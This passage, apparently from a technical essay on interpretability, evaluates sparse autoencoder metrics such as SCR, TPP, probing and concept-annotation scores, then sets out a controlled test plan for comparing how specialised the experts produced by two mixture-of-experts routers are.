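SCR distinguishes these four SAEs better than automated interpretation does, but that doesn't make it valid. With N = 10, SCR scores fell during training for two of the four SAEs, and with N = 50 or more, both SCR and TPP scores fell for all four. Chanin takes this as a sign that the metrics are wrong. But the lower scores may be accurate, because training can make latents worse in some respects, as feature absorption shows.

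The stronger evidence against SCR comes from artificial data with 16,384 known directions. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and measured their true quality by how closely their directions matched the known ones. With N = 10, SCR had a rank correlation of 0.65 with true quality, but a perfect SAE, built from the known directions, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With N = 500, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower.

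TPP's correlation with true quality was −0.03 at N = 10. It rose to 0.60 at N = 500, but it was even higher, 0.71, when the tasks used directions that the SAEs were too small to represent. This suggests TPP was measuring something other than how well the SAEs had learned the directions in the task. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

Standard probing did better. With 16 latents, its correlation with true quality ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the type of task. The correlation was lowest on tasks with a single direction, where accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE even though true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The synthetic tasks can't validate the 113 real datasets in sae-probes, so the main arguments for the sae-probes version are its low noise and its ability to separate different architectures.

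Researchers more often compare similar SAEs. For this case, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. The choice of variant accounted for about a quarter of the variation in sae-probes scores with one or five latents, more than chance would explain. Most of the rest was fluctuation between checkpoints. With 16 latents, a different variant scored highest for each seed, but this would happen 38% of the time if all four were equally good, so it doesn't show that they differ.

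Another way to test a metric is to damage an SAE in a known way and see whether the score falls. Chanin shuffled the decoder so that each latent added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, but the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the automated interpretation score at 0.790. The latter two evaluations use only the latents' activations, so they can't detect wrong decoder directions.

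### Checking latents against labelled concepts

The directions in artificial data have no meaning to a person, so they can't show whether latents match human concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this with labelled photographs in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs on two image models, using one dataset of birds labelled for 312 attributes and another of everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object.

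To compute their matching score, they select up to three latents for each concept and count the concept as present when any of them is active. They then calculate F1 against the human labels and average over concepts. A larger dictionary has more chances of an accidental match, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE to compare SAEs of different sizes.

The second score uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. The score rises if the latents for "spotted" switch on and those for "plain" switch off.

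Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Both of their scores were clearly higher for the trained SAEs, and the image-pair score was near zero for the controls. Three existing scores did worse:

- The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are, hardly changed.
- Another score, which trains a predictor to relate latents to concepts, separated the three cases on everyday scenes but not on birds.
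- A score for how well the SAE preserves which images are close to each other was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

The first two metrics were designed for individual latents, but Klotz and colleagues averaged them over whole SAEs, so this result doesn't show that the metrics fail in their intended use. The untrained SAE, like the frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, tests only whether training the SAE matters.

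Two metrics can pass this check and still rank SAEs differently. For one architecture on the bird data, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but the matched latents responded less reliably to the edited images. Across SAEs for everyday scenes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated, or negatively correlated when each concept had a single latent.

Making the image pairs took a lot of work. For everyday scenes, Klotz and colleagues generated 9,000 pairs, checked 3,992 by hand and kept 2,534. At one minute per pair, checking alone would take about 67 hours. For birds, they kept 2,933 of 3,063 pairs, but people checked only those an automatic classifier had flagged. In a blind recheck, reviewers rejected about 11% of a sample of unflagged pairs.

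The scores also give no credit to a latent that represents a concept missing from the dataset's labels. The latents matched to "orange upperparts" were most active on four birds with orange feathers, but three of the birds lacked that label because the orange was on their underparts. The latents may represent orange in general, which is a clear concept but not one the dataset labels.

### Practical tasks as an alternative

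Another approach is to measure whether a method is useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers should start from a real goal and measure progress on proxy tasks for it. For example, a team that wants to detect harmful requests could test whether SAE latents detect them better than a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

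Comparing the results with those of a simple method makes this test demanding. According to Chanin's summary of earlier work, classifiers that used SAE latents were less accurate than ordinary logistic regression, and steering a model with SAEs worked worse than prompting it. An explanation score alone would not have shown either result.

Proxy tasks can also drift from their purpose. SCR began as a practical method for removing a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant cue. The benchmark version uses two datasets and a fixed number of latents, and with some settings its score falls as SAEs get better. A task can become too easy, as probing for single directions did in Chanin's artificial data. A team can reduce these risks by keeping some tasks out of tuning and replacing tasks that no longer separate good methods from bad ones.

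Success on a practical task also doesn't show that a latent has one meaning. A latent that is active on both harmful requests and recipes would do well at detecting harmful requests in any dataset without recipes. Practical tasks are therefore best suited to testing claims about usefulness, and claims about specialisation need a separate test.

### A test plan for two routers

Suppose researchers claim that router A produces more specialised experts than router B because the average vocabulary entropy is 0.33 with A and 0.37 with B. They first have to define "specialised". Here, it means that an expert has one learned role, and that a short description of that role predicts what the expert does to the model's output.

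This definition leads to a measure that doesn't use entropy. A language model writes a description of at most 15 words for each expert, and the instructions forbid listing several roles. The researchers then remove the expert's output at various points in new texts and record which next tokens become more or less likely. A judge sees the description and two sets of these changes, one from this expert and one from another expert in the same layer, and picks the set that fits the description. Guessing is right 50% of the time, and a description that is too broad should not help the judge do better, as in McCann's discrimination score.

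The researchers train six pairs of models, using the same data and seed within each pair, and check that both routers lead to similar perplexity. They count each pair, rather than each expert, as one comparison. If the routers were equally good, the chance that either one would win all six pairs would be 1 in 32.

The comparison also needs the following controls:

- **Null baseline.** The researchers train a third set of models with a random table in place of the router. They also run the test on untrained models and with shuffled descriptions, which should score close to 50%.
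- **Matched load.** They calculate entropy from 500 tokens per expert, and the two experts that the judge compares have similar loads and similarly large effects. Experts with fewer than 500 tokens count as 50%, so a router can't gain by leaving its worst experts unused.
- **Held-out contexts.** The test texts come from different sources than the texts used to write the descriptions. They include passages where an expert's usual tokens appear in an unusual context.
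- **Human ratings.** People who don't know which router they are rating do the judge's task for 100 random experts from each. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 between experts, the difference between routers has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

Before seeing any results, the researchers also decide that a difference of less than 5 percentage points in the judge's accuracy is too small to support the claim. The results might look like this:

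| Measure | Router A | Router B | Random table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary entropy, all tokens | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Vocabulary entropy, 500 tokens per expert | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Judge picks the right effects | 71% | 70% | 69% |
| People pick the right effects | 68% | 69% | 67% |

Most of the entropy gap disappears with equal samples, so it came mainly from differences in load. If the 95% confidence interval for the judge's difference between A and B runs from −2 to 4 percentage points, it excludes the 5 points the researchers required, and the claim fails. An interval from −2 to 9 would be inconclusive, and the researchers would need more training runs.

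If the judge preferred A by 8 points but people found no difference, the judge might favour the kind of text that A's experts handle, and the researchers would have to explain the disagreement before accepting the claim. If both the judge and people preferred A to B by 8 points, and the random table did as well as A, the claim would hold as stated, but the researchers couldn't credit A's learned choice of tokens for the improvement.
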